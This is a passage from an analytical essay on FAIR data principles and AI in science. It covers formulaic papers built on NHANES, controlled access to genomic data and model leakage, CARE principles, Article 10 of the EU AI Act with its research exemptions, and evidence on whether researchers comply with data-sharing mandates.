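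Good records make faults easier to find, but in these cases that is only part of the answer. A careful modeller can count the ligands per protein or read about the volunteers, and then limit the claims or adjust the statistics. But a description can't supply missing data, as with the photographs of mostly pale skin. Wu and colleagues improved DAVIS by adding data. A description also can't correct a fault that its writers haven't noticed. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that PDBbind also contains several common errors in the structures themselves, which may make models less accurate.

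### Cheap papers from a good health survey

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) recruits around 10,000 people every two years for interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Its latest release covers more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data without registering, and free software packages load them directly into the programs researchers use for statistics and machine learning.

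Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, connect this ease of access to a surge in weak studies. They note that such automated retrieval is consistent with the FAIR guideline on standard protocols. Their search found 341 papers that linked a single factor in NHANES to a single health condition. About four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

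These papers are a problem partly because testing many variables produces false positives. If a researcher tests 700 variables against a condition that none of them affects, about 35 will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance (p below 0.05) by chance. If a paper reports one of these results without mentioning the other tests, readers can mistake it for a discovery.

Suchak and colleagues examined the 28 papers about depression, each of which reported a significant result. They treated the 28 results as one investigation and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which raises each p-value to allow for the number of tests:

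corrected p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) ÷ k

Here m is the number of tests and k is the result's rank, counting from the smallest p-value. For 28 tests, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. A study of muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008 and tied for 14th and 15th place, so its corrected value is 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 ÷ 15, or 0.059, which no longer passes. Only 13 of the 28 results passed after the correction.

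The number of tests to correct for is debatable, because nobody knows how many analyses produced nothing and stayed unpublished. Counting them would make the correction stricter. The correction can also reject true results and let misleading ones through. Suchak and colleagues don't accuse any individual paper. They suspect that AI tools and paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made manuscripts, are behind much of the growth. The timing fits, but they don't establish who or what wrote the papers.

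Some researchers also seem to have chosen their years selectively. Two papers examined the link between diabetes and a measure of inflammation. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020. Only four of the 14 papers about this measure used all the available years. NHANES's good records helped researchers produce the weak studies, but they also helped Suchak and colleagues expose them, because NHANES documents which variables it collected in each survey.

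*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found 411 NHANES papers that examined the same factor and outcome in the same population as at least one other paper. The number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same dietary and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease.

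Repetition can make a poor result look well established. Three of the redundant papers reported that low vitamin D is associated with depression. In a more thorough analysis of NHANES, the association disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. The three papers had 30 citations in total on Google Scholar, and the more thorough analysis had two.

### Would controlled access have prevented the surge?

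One reply is that NHANES could require researchers to apply for access and still be FAIR. Suchak and colleagues recommend something like this, in which each project has a numbered application that readers can look up. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) go further and call for both controlled access and advance registration of each analysis.

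Spick and colleagues used publication counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast how many papers would use each of a range of health datasets, then compared the forecasts with the actual numbers. For nine datasets, the number of papers far exceeded the forecast, reaching a combined 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than expected. The titles had also become more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US database of deaths and other health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025.

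They blame permissive access, but their own list of datasets only partly supports that explanation. The table lists the nine datasets that surged and then five that did not.

| Dataset | Access | Papers in 2025 compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | Open | 17.4 times |
| TriNetX (hospital records) | Institutional licence | 8.0 times |
| FAERS (reports of side effects from drugs) | Open | 5.6 times |
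| FinnGen (Finnish genetic data) | Application, but summary results are open | 5.5 times |
| Global Burden of Disease | Open | 3.2 times |
| CHARLS (survey of older people in China) | Application | 2.9 times |
| NHANES | Open | 2.4 times |
| UK Biobank | Application, but summary genetic results are open | 2.3 times |
| MIMIC (intensive-care records) | Credentials | 2.3 times |
| gnomAD (human genetic variants) | Open | 1.1 times |
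| SEER (US cancer registry) | Application | 1.1 times |
| GTEx (gene activity in human tissues) | Open | 1.0 times |
| PRIDE (protein measurements) | Open | 0.9 times |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas | Open through an interface for software | 0.8 times |

Five of the nine datasets whose use in papers surged restrict access to at least some of their data. Papers using FinnGen and UK Biobank typically relied on the open summary results, which supports the argument for restrictions. Open summary results are less likely to explain the surge for TriNetX, CHARLS and MIMIC, and the use of several open collections of molecular data hardly grew. A better explanation may be that the surging datasets make it easy to produce a plausible paper about a familiar disease with standard methods, regardless of who can access them.

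The counts also don't measure quality, because Spick and colleagues did not review the papers. Some of the growth has good causes, such as new data at UK Biobank. The 11,577 extra papers are therefore a sign of a problem, but they are not necessarily all bad science.

Controlled access works only if somebody enforces the conditions. UK Biobank reviews each project, publishes its aims and requires papers to state their application number. In *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025) checked 321 papers that used its data and found that 7 per cent had no valid application number and 25 per cent differed substantially from the published aims. They deliberately chose topics popular with producers of formulaic papers, so the rates for all UK Biobank research are probably lower. The biobank may also have approved some of the changes without announcing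 them. Still, the published aims made it possible to detect the changes, and nobody could do the same check for NHANES.

Some journals have responded by restricting the papers instead of the data. *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* (Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025) explains that PLOS journals now automatically reject such studies unless the researchers validate the results with further work, such as an experiment. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that the rejection rate for these papers at one PLOS journal rose from 40 to 94 per cent.

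Ide and Nakayama worry that this is too strict and will discourage honest early-stage research. Cunha and colleagues themselves say that open datasets are especially valuable to researchers who can't afford to collect their own, and those researchers may also be least able to pay for an additional experiment. Ide and Nakayama prefer the approach of several Japanese health studies, which invite outside researchers to apply or collaborate. Their claim that frequent reuse tends to signal FAIR-aligned quality is less convincing, because more than a hundred papers used the untraceable stroke and diabetes tables from Kaggle.

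Defenders also reply that FAIR concerns the data, and that the NHANES data are sound. They are right, and the survey is not to blame for bad statistics. But FAIR aims to make reuse easier, and it does so for careless researchers as well as careful ones. A weak study now takes much less time to write, while reviewers need as long as ever to spot it. Carly Strasser, who has worked in open science as a tool builder and funder, accepts part of this criticism. In *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI* (2026), Strasser agrees that rigour is the goal and openness a way to reach it, and adds that making data accessible is not enough.

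### Models that can reveal restricted records

Some data could harm the people they describe if anybody could download them. Human genomes are an example, because people can't change their genome and share much of it with relatives. Repositories therefore release many genomic datasets only to approved researchers. Sharing a model trained on these data with people who haven't been approved can undermine that restriction.

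Suppose a clinic deposits the genomes of 500 patients with a hereditary heart condition in a controlled repository. An approved group uses them to train a generative model that produces artificial genomes, then publishes the weights. The group hasn't shared any patient's file, but models often fit their training examples better than similar examples outside the training set. Someone who already has a person's genome, perhaps from a family-history website, could calculate the probability the model assigns to it. An unusually high probability would suggest that the person was among the 500 and therefore has the condition. In worse cases, a model may reproduce memorised parts of its training data.

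In March 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded with *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). It reminds researchers that they may not give controlled-access data, or anything derived from them, to unauthorised users, and this includes entering either into public AI tools. NIH also prohibits researchers from sharing generative models trained on human genomic data from its controlled-access repositories, or the parameters of those models.

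This precaution applies regardless of how much a particular model reveals. A model trained on a million genomes may reveal almost nothing about any one person, but its makers still can't share it freely. NIH seems to recognise this drawback. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (May 2025) asked for ways to reduce leakage while still encouraging innovation.

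In December 2025 NIH proposed a common set of rules for deciding which data about research participants need controlled access. According to a summary by CITI Program, a research training provider, the list includes precise locations, biometric identifiers, personal health and financial data, individual clinical trial results, and images of the face or head, as well as genomes. Institutions could still share such data openly if participants had consented and the risk was very low, or if the law required it.

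FAIR allows controlled access, which almost completely answers the objection in this case. A repository can publish a full description of a restricted model, give the model a persistent identifier and release the weights only to approved researchers. Provenance records also help enforce restrictions, because a repository can block a model trained on restricted genomes only if the model's record lists its training data.

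FAIR offers no guidance on which models are sensitive, and people can easily overlook the risk. A biologist might hide the exact locations of two ponds with rare frogs, as FAIR permits, and then publish a model trained on the full data. If the model predicts which species live at a given location, poachers could query it across the county and look for the two places where it predicts the rare frogs.

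### Biological data that some researchers want to restrict

Data may be kept from a model to prevent misuse as well as to protect privacy. Biologists have long shared data about viruses and bacteria freely, which helped researchers respond quickly to COVID-19. As AI models of biology improve, some researchers worry that a small part of these data could help a model's users cause harm deliberately. Proposals published in 2025 and 2026 would sort biological data by risk, leave most of it open and require approval for access to the most sensitive part. Some developers already take precautions. The makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences released in 2025, trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants.

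The FAIR principles neither require nor forbid such limits. Consistent labels make the limits easier to apply, because a developer can filter out a category of data only if the records are labeled as belonging to it. A data standard can't settle the difficult questions of which data are dangerous enough to restrict and who should decide. Restrictions would do little to contain data that many people have already copied, and restricting too broad a category would slow work on vaccines and treatments. There is little public evidence yet on how much such limits reduce the risk.

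### Who gives permission

In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood samples to university researchers. They understood that the research was about diabetes, which was common in their community. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry. Many members had not agreed to these studies and found them deeply offensive. The university paid a settlement in 2010 and returned the samples.

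The case shows that reuse, which FAIR aims to encourage, can itself be the harm, although no AI model was involved. Describing the samples perfectly would have made them easier to find and use for other studies. It would have prevented the offence only if the description had recorded the limits of the consent and somebody had respected them.

The CARE principles address this problem for Indigenous peoples, who number more than 476 million in over 90 countries. An international group within the Research Data Alliance created them in 2019 to complement FAIR. The four principles are:

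- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** they should have the power to decide how others use the data and present them.
- **Responsibility:** people who use the data should be open about how, and should support the community's ability to work with data itself.
- **Ethics:** the community's own view of possible harms should count, including harms that might come later.

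Suppose three of the twelve ponds are on an Indigenous community's land, and its members regard the frogs there as sacred. The biologist can give the file a clear licence and meet all fifteen FAIR requirements without speaking to them. FAIR requires a licence, but it doesn't require that the person granting it had the right to decide how the data may be used. Under CARE, the community would take part in that decision before the biologist deposited the file, and might allow a conservation study but refuse commercial use.

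FAIR's defenders can fairly reply that the two sets of principles work together. The repository can enforce the community's decision through the access controls that FAIR allows, and the metadata can include the conditions so that software can apply them. This argument holds as long as someone has given the community the authority to decide, which FAIR alone doesn't require.

AI makes permission harder to withdraw. If the community changes its mind, the repository can take down the three ponds' data, and good provenance records can identify every model trained on it. But removing what those models learned from the data usually means retraining them without it, and the community has to rely on each model's owner to do that.

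## What funders and regulators require and whether researchers comply

Few rules on research data oblige anyone to retrain a model when a community withdraws its data. Funders mostly want researchers to document and share what they produce so that others can reuse it. The EU's AI Act focuses more on whether training data suit an AI system's purpose, but it exempts much scientific research.

### European funding rules

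Everyone who receives a grant from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, signs an agreement with an article on open science, *Communication, Dissemination, Open Science and Visibility* (2022), which requires them to manage the data they generate "responsibly, in line with the FAIR principles". They must write a data management plan, deposit the data in a trusted repository, and publish open metadata with persistent identifiers. The data must also be open, unless the researchers justify an exception in the plan, for instance to protect a commercial interest. The plan is due by the sixth month of the project, according to the *Horizon Europe Open Science Guide*. The funder can reduce the grant of anyone who breaks these rules.

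In the article, FAIR serves mainly to make data reusable and, to a lesser extent, to let others check it. Grant holders must tell users about any tools needed "to re-use or validate the data".

The Horizon Europe duties cover only data that the project generates. A team that spends its grant training a model on the Kaggle stroke table has generated no patient data, so the article does not require the team to document where the patients came from. The model counts as another research output, and the rules for those are less strict. The programme's template, *Horizon Europe Data Management Plan*, tells grant holders to consider which of the FAIR questions apply to such outputs and to "strive to provide sufficient detail" about sharing them.

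The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) come closer to treating FAIR as a safeguard, but they are not binding. Under them, researchers are accountable for anything they produce with AI and should disclose substantial use. A footnote to the advice on transparency suggests giving the tool's name, version and date, sharing prompts and outputs where relevant, and making the final output FAIR "wherever possible". A biologist who used a commercial model to read the Victorian notebooks could do all of this, but couldn't document the model's training data, which the footnote does not cover.

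RAISE, a European Commission initiative to pool resources for AI in science, links FAIR and responsible AI most directly. Its *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* page describes a working group tasked with finding policies that ensure AI "strengthens openness, integrity and reproducibility", while "promoting FAIR research practices". So far this task has not led to a rule. The group's members are helping to write a research agenda and held a workshop on it in October 2026.

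### Rules and programmes in the United States

Since January 2023, researchers who apply to NIH for funding to generate scientific data have had to submit a plan for managing and sharing the data. The approved plan becomes a condition of the award. Researchers should share the data by publication or the end of the award, whichever comes first. NIH encourages practices consistent with FAIR but does not require them. Its stated reasons for data sharing include validating results and reusing data. NIH separately restricts the sharing of models trained on its controlled genomic data.

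In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery, a programme that funds improvements to existing datasets. NSF explained that many valuable datasets "are not accessible, interoperable or ready to be used by automated AI systems". The programme aims for reuse and faster discovery. NSF also says the data should be trusted and fit for their scientific purpose, which goes further than FAIR because none of FAIR's fifteen requirements concerns fitness for a purpose.

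Two presidential orders of 2025 also affect research data. *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, issued in May, requires federal agencies to rely on science that is reproducible, transparent and open about its errors and uncertainty. It also covers the release of data and model code behind research that influences important policies. The order uses openness as a safeguard but isn't based on the FAIR principles. Senior political appointees judge violations, and thousands of scientists objected in an open letter that officials could use this power to dismiss findings they disliked. In Bovens's terms, the order creates a forum that can impose consequences, but its judgements will improve science only if researchers trust it.

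The November 2025 order *Launching the Genesis Mission* directs the Department of Energy to combine federal datasets, supercomputers and AI models on one platform. Its plan for preparing the first datasets includes metadata and provenance tracking. The order is meant to speed up discovery, so any help with accountability would be a side effect.

### Article 10 of the AI Act and the fifteen FAIR requirements

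Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, which include many AI-based medical devices and systems for decisions such as hiring. The table compares each FAIR requirement with the article's current wording, as given in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. Article 10 also refers to Article 4a, which sets the conditions under which developers may use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias.

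| FAIR requirement | Nearest duty in Article 10 or 4a |
|---|---|
| F1: persistent identifiers | None |
| F2: rich metadata | Attention to how the developer collected and prepared the data, but not to help strangers find them |
| F3: metadata include the data's identifier | None |
| F4: searchable index | None |
| A1: retrieval through the identifier | None |
| A1.1: open and free protocol | None |
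| A1.2: checks on identity and permission | Strict access controls for sensitive personal data |
| A2: metadata outlive the data | Deletion of the sensitive data after use, with a record of why the developer needed them |
| I1: formal, shared language | None |
| I2: FAIR vocabularies | None |
| I3: specific links to other data | None |
| R1: accurate and relevant attributes | Assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and an assessment of their suitability |
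| R1.1: clear licence | No licence, but the original purpose of collecting any personal data |
| R1.2: detailed provenance | The origin of the data, and any labelling, cleaning, updating or merging |
| R1.3: standards of the field | None |

Nine of the fifteen requirements have no counterpart, and only provenance has a close one. FAIR helps people find and use other people's data, while Article 10 requires developers who already have data to show an authority that the data are good enough. The technical documentation goes to regulators and assessors, so developers could comply fully without telling other scientists which dataset they used.

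Article 10 also contains duties that FAIR lacks. Datasets must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must check for harmful biases and gaps in the data, and consider where and in what setting people will use the system. The collection of mostly pale-skinned photographs would probably fail these requirements if somebody used it to build a skin cancer detector for the general public. The Act also defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation", and the leaky frog test arguably did not provide one.

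These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring, and a year later for products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can also limit Article 10 for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. A company could therefore start selling a high-risk medical device with poorly documented training data in 2027 and have no obligations under Article 10 until it significantly changed the design, though it would still have to comply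 with medical device law.

### When a research model falls under the Act

The EU AI Act has two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into use, even if the developer plans to sell it. Recital 25, an explanatory passage in the Act, justifies the exemptions as a way to support innovation and respect freedom of science.

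*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) examines four medical examples of the exemption for scientific use.

| Situation | Exempt? |
|---|---|
| A university builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only for research | Yes |
| A hospital's research unit builds a system to diagnose lung cancer and uses it in routine care | No |
| A university buys a company's lung cancer system and uses it only for research | No |
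| Developers start building a melanoma detector for patients, then finish it and use it only for research | Unclear |

The university that bought a commercial system loses the exemption because the company didn't develop it solely for research. This matters less because most of the duties fall on the company. The fourth case is unclear because "sole purpose" could mean what the developers originally intended or what they eventually did. Meszaros and colleagues think companies could also abuse the wording by calling a commercial project research for as long as that was convenient.

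The exemption for development doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, which need consent from participants and approval from the authorities. Meszaros and colleagues argue that running a diagnostic model on live patient data may count as such a test even if the hospital hides the results from its doctors and no patient's treatment changes, because the model is being used for its intended purpose. Researchers who are only checking whether the data transfer works may still be exempt. The Act doesn't define "real-world conditions", so a careful hospital would ask the authorities before starting.

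Putting a model online can also end the exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that a model with a user interface counts as an AI system, which can include a demonstration on a laboratory's website. The warning is sensible, but a free demonstration doesn't necessarily put a system on the market, because the Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Whether a university's web page meets that requirement is debatable.

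A model that loses the exemption falls under Article 10 only if it is also high-risk. If a county council used the frog model to decide where to build a pond, the model would no longer be purely for research, but it probably still wouldn't be high-risk. The same is true of most scientific models. The Act might eventually keep a badly documented stroke model out of hospitals, but it does nothing about 125 papers based on untraceable patients, so journals and funders have to deal with those papers.

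### Whether researchers keep their promises

The simplest way to test whether researchers share data as their plans and statements promise is to ask for the data. Couture, Blake and colleagues did this in *A funder-imposed data publication requirement seldom inspired data sharing* (2018), for environmental projects that a public trust had funded in Alaska after the Exxon Valdez oil spill on condition that the data became public. They recovered data from only 26 per cent of 315 projects. Half of the failures happened because the team could no longer reach the researchers, and only 12 per cent because researchers refused. Much of the missing data would probably have survived if each project had deposited its files before it ended, which supports the FAIR approach. Many of the projects date from before modern repositories, so newer projects probably do better.

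In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested whether researchers share data after saying they would. They emailed requests for the data behind 1,792 biomedical articles whose authors had declared they were willing to share it, and received data for only 122 (6.8 per cent). Some authors may have missed the email or had doubts about a request from strangers, but statements that so rarely lead to data are of little use to someone who needs to check a model's training data.

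A rule can work much better when a journal enforces it before publication. In *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data* (2013), Vines, Andrew and colleagues looked for the data behind papers that used the same kind of genetic analysis. Journals that only recommended archiving did hardly better than journals with no policy. When a journal required both archiving and a statement in the paper of where the data were, the odds of finding the data online were almost a thousand times higher than with no policy. (Odds exaggerate the difference, since a rise from 2 to 95 per cent would multiply them by about that much.) The journals weren't assigned their policies at random, and those with strict rules may attract researchers who share anyway, but it is hard to explain such a large effect that way.

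These tests measure only whether data are available, and there is less evidence about the other parts of FAIR. *FAIR in Practice*, a 2018 study of British research, found that explicit use of the principles was limited and that, even where people knew the term, it largely described what they already did. The UK has since set up BioFAIR, a national service for FAIR life-science data that costs £34 million over five years, according to EOSC's *BioFAIR*. A director at UKRI, the public body that funds BioFAIR, again emphasised reuse, telling the Earlham Institute that the service's purpose was "maximising the value of biological data".

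BioFAIR is now trying to measure its own effect. Earlham Institute's *BioFAIR Evaluation*, a contract notice from September 2026, commissions a report on whether the principles are "genuinely taking hold" in British life sciences, a question still open ten years after they appeared. In a related monitoring project, a company called DataSeer will use AI to scan thousands of articles for signs of open science, according to Knowledgespeak's *DataSeer partners with Research Consulting to support BioFAIR monitoring and evaluation*. The scan should provide a baseline and show whether researchers' habits change. Like other audits of documentation, however, it can't establish whether a dataset is complete or its stated provenance is true.

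ELIXIR-UK's *FAIR-in-action Bridge* project draws on interviews with data management leads at 11 universities and groups the obstacles to making data FAIR into problems of access, culture and practice. The project plans to write two guides, one on how to make data FAIR and the other on how to persuade colleagues to do it. The plan for a second guide suggests that instructions alone haven't been enough.

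### Who pays, and who benefits

Preparing data properly takes time and mostly benefits other people. If the biologist spends two weeks documenting the pond file, a modeller may save two weeks and publish a paper. The biologist may get a citation, but most promotion committees would rather see another article. The best reason to do the work is that a modeller may reuse the file next year, but that doesn't always persuade researchers.

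Society may still gain overall. In 2018 the consultancy PwC estimated for the European Commission that the lack of FAIR research data cost the European economy at least 10.2 billion euros a year. That figure depends on assumptions about how much time and storage good records would save, so the waste could be large, but its size is uncertain. The estimate also concerns efficiency and provides little evidence about whether models are more trustworthy.

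Horizon Europe and NIH cover some of the cost of data management by letting projects charge it to the grant. But a grant lasts a few years, and its data may be useful for decades. Horizon Europe asks each project, in its template, to explain how it will ensure long-term preservation, although the team may have disbanded when the costs come due. NIH lets researchers pay a repository in advance, but this helps only if the repository keeps operating.

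Repositories often depend on short-term grants. FlyBase, a database of fruit fly genetics, asked laboratories for donations in 2025 after the US government cut off research grants to Harvard University, where some of its staff worked. *The missing link in FAIR data policy*, which proposes setting aside about 1 per cent of research funding for such databases, warns that uncertain funding also threatens their expert workforce. One per cent of Horizon Europe's whole budget would be roughly 130 million euros a year, a large sum for databases but very little compared with the cost of collecting the data again. The money would also pay for curators, who can check records that busy researchers filled in carelessly, which a rule alone can't do.

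### Mandates and box-ticking

Critics of mandates say, with good reason, that researchers do the minimum needed to satisfy the form. A data management plan describes data that mostly don't exist yet, and a researcher can write a plausible one in an afternoon from a colleague's template. The Pistoia Alliance's *What does the FAIR data ecosystem look like in 2036?*, an article from an association of life-science companies, describes people who declare their data findable because the files are "in a lake" (a large central store). It adds that most people think there are four principles rather than fifteen. Someone with that understanding can answer every question on the form honestly and still produce records that nobody can use.

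But voluntary sharing has a poor record too, and the results from the genetics journals suggest that strict rules can work where weak ones fail. The timing of the check probably explains the difference. A journal can refuse to publish a paper until the data are in a repository, which gives the researcher a reason to deposit them, whereas the Alaskan funder had already paid for most of the work when the data became due. Funders could hold back the last payment until someone has opened the deposited files and confirmed that they match the plan.

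A funder could thoroughly check a random tenth of projects and publish the results, since opening the files wouldn't guarantee quality and checking every project this way would cost too much. Researchers who didn't know whether their project would be chosen would have a reason to do the work properly. For biomedical models, the check should start with where the data came from, which nobody could establish for the stroke papers.

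Funders can achieve some of what a mandate would by paying for the work. NSF's programme pays communities to improve datasets that people already want to reuse, so the effort is likely to be useful. It won't cover the thousands of small files like the biologist's, for which a simple deposit rule is cheaper.

### What compliance figures can show about models

If a funder announced that 95 per cent of its projects had deposited their data, that would show that the rule works and that other people can probably get the data. It would not show how many projects trained models, whether those models used the deposited data, or whether their results were right. The 95 per cent could include the group with the leaky frog model, or a team that trained its model on untraceable patient data from somebody else and deposited only its own test results.

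A funder that wanted to know about models would have to draw its sample from models. It could choose 50 at random and ask four questions about each:

- Can an outsider find the exact version of the training data?
- Did the licence and any consent allow this use?
- Were the test data independent of the training data?
- Does a named person reply when somebody reports a mistake?

Good FAIR records would be enough to answer the first question and much of the second. Answering the third would require someone who knows the subject, and answering the fourth would require an email. At about two days per model, checking all 50 would take one person roughly five months and cost far less than rerunning them.
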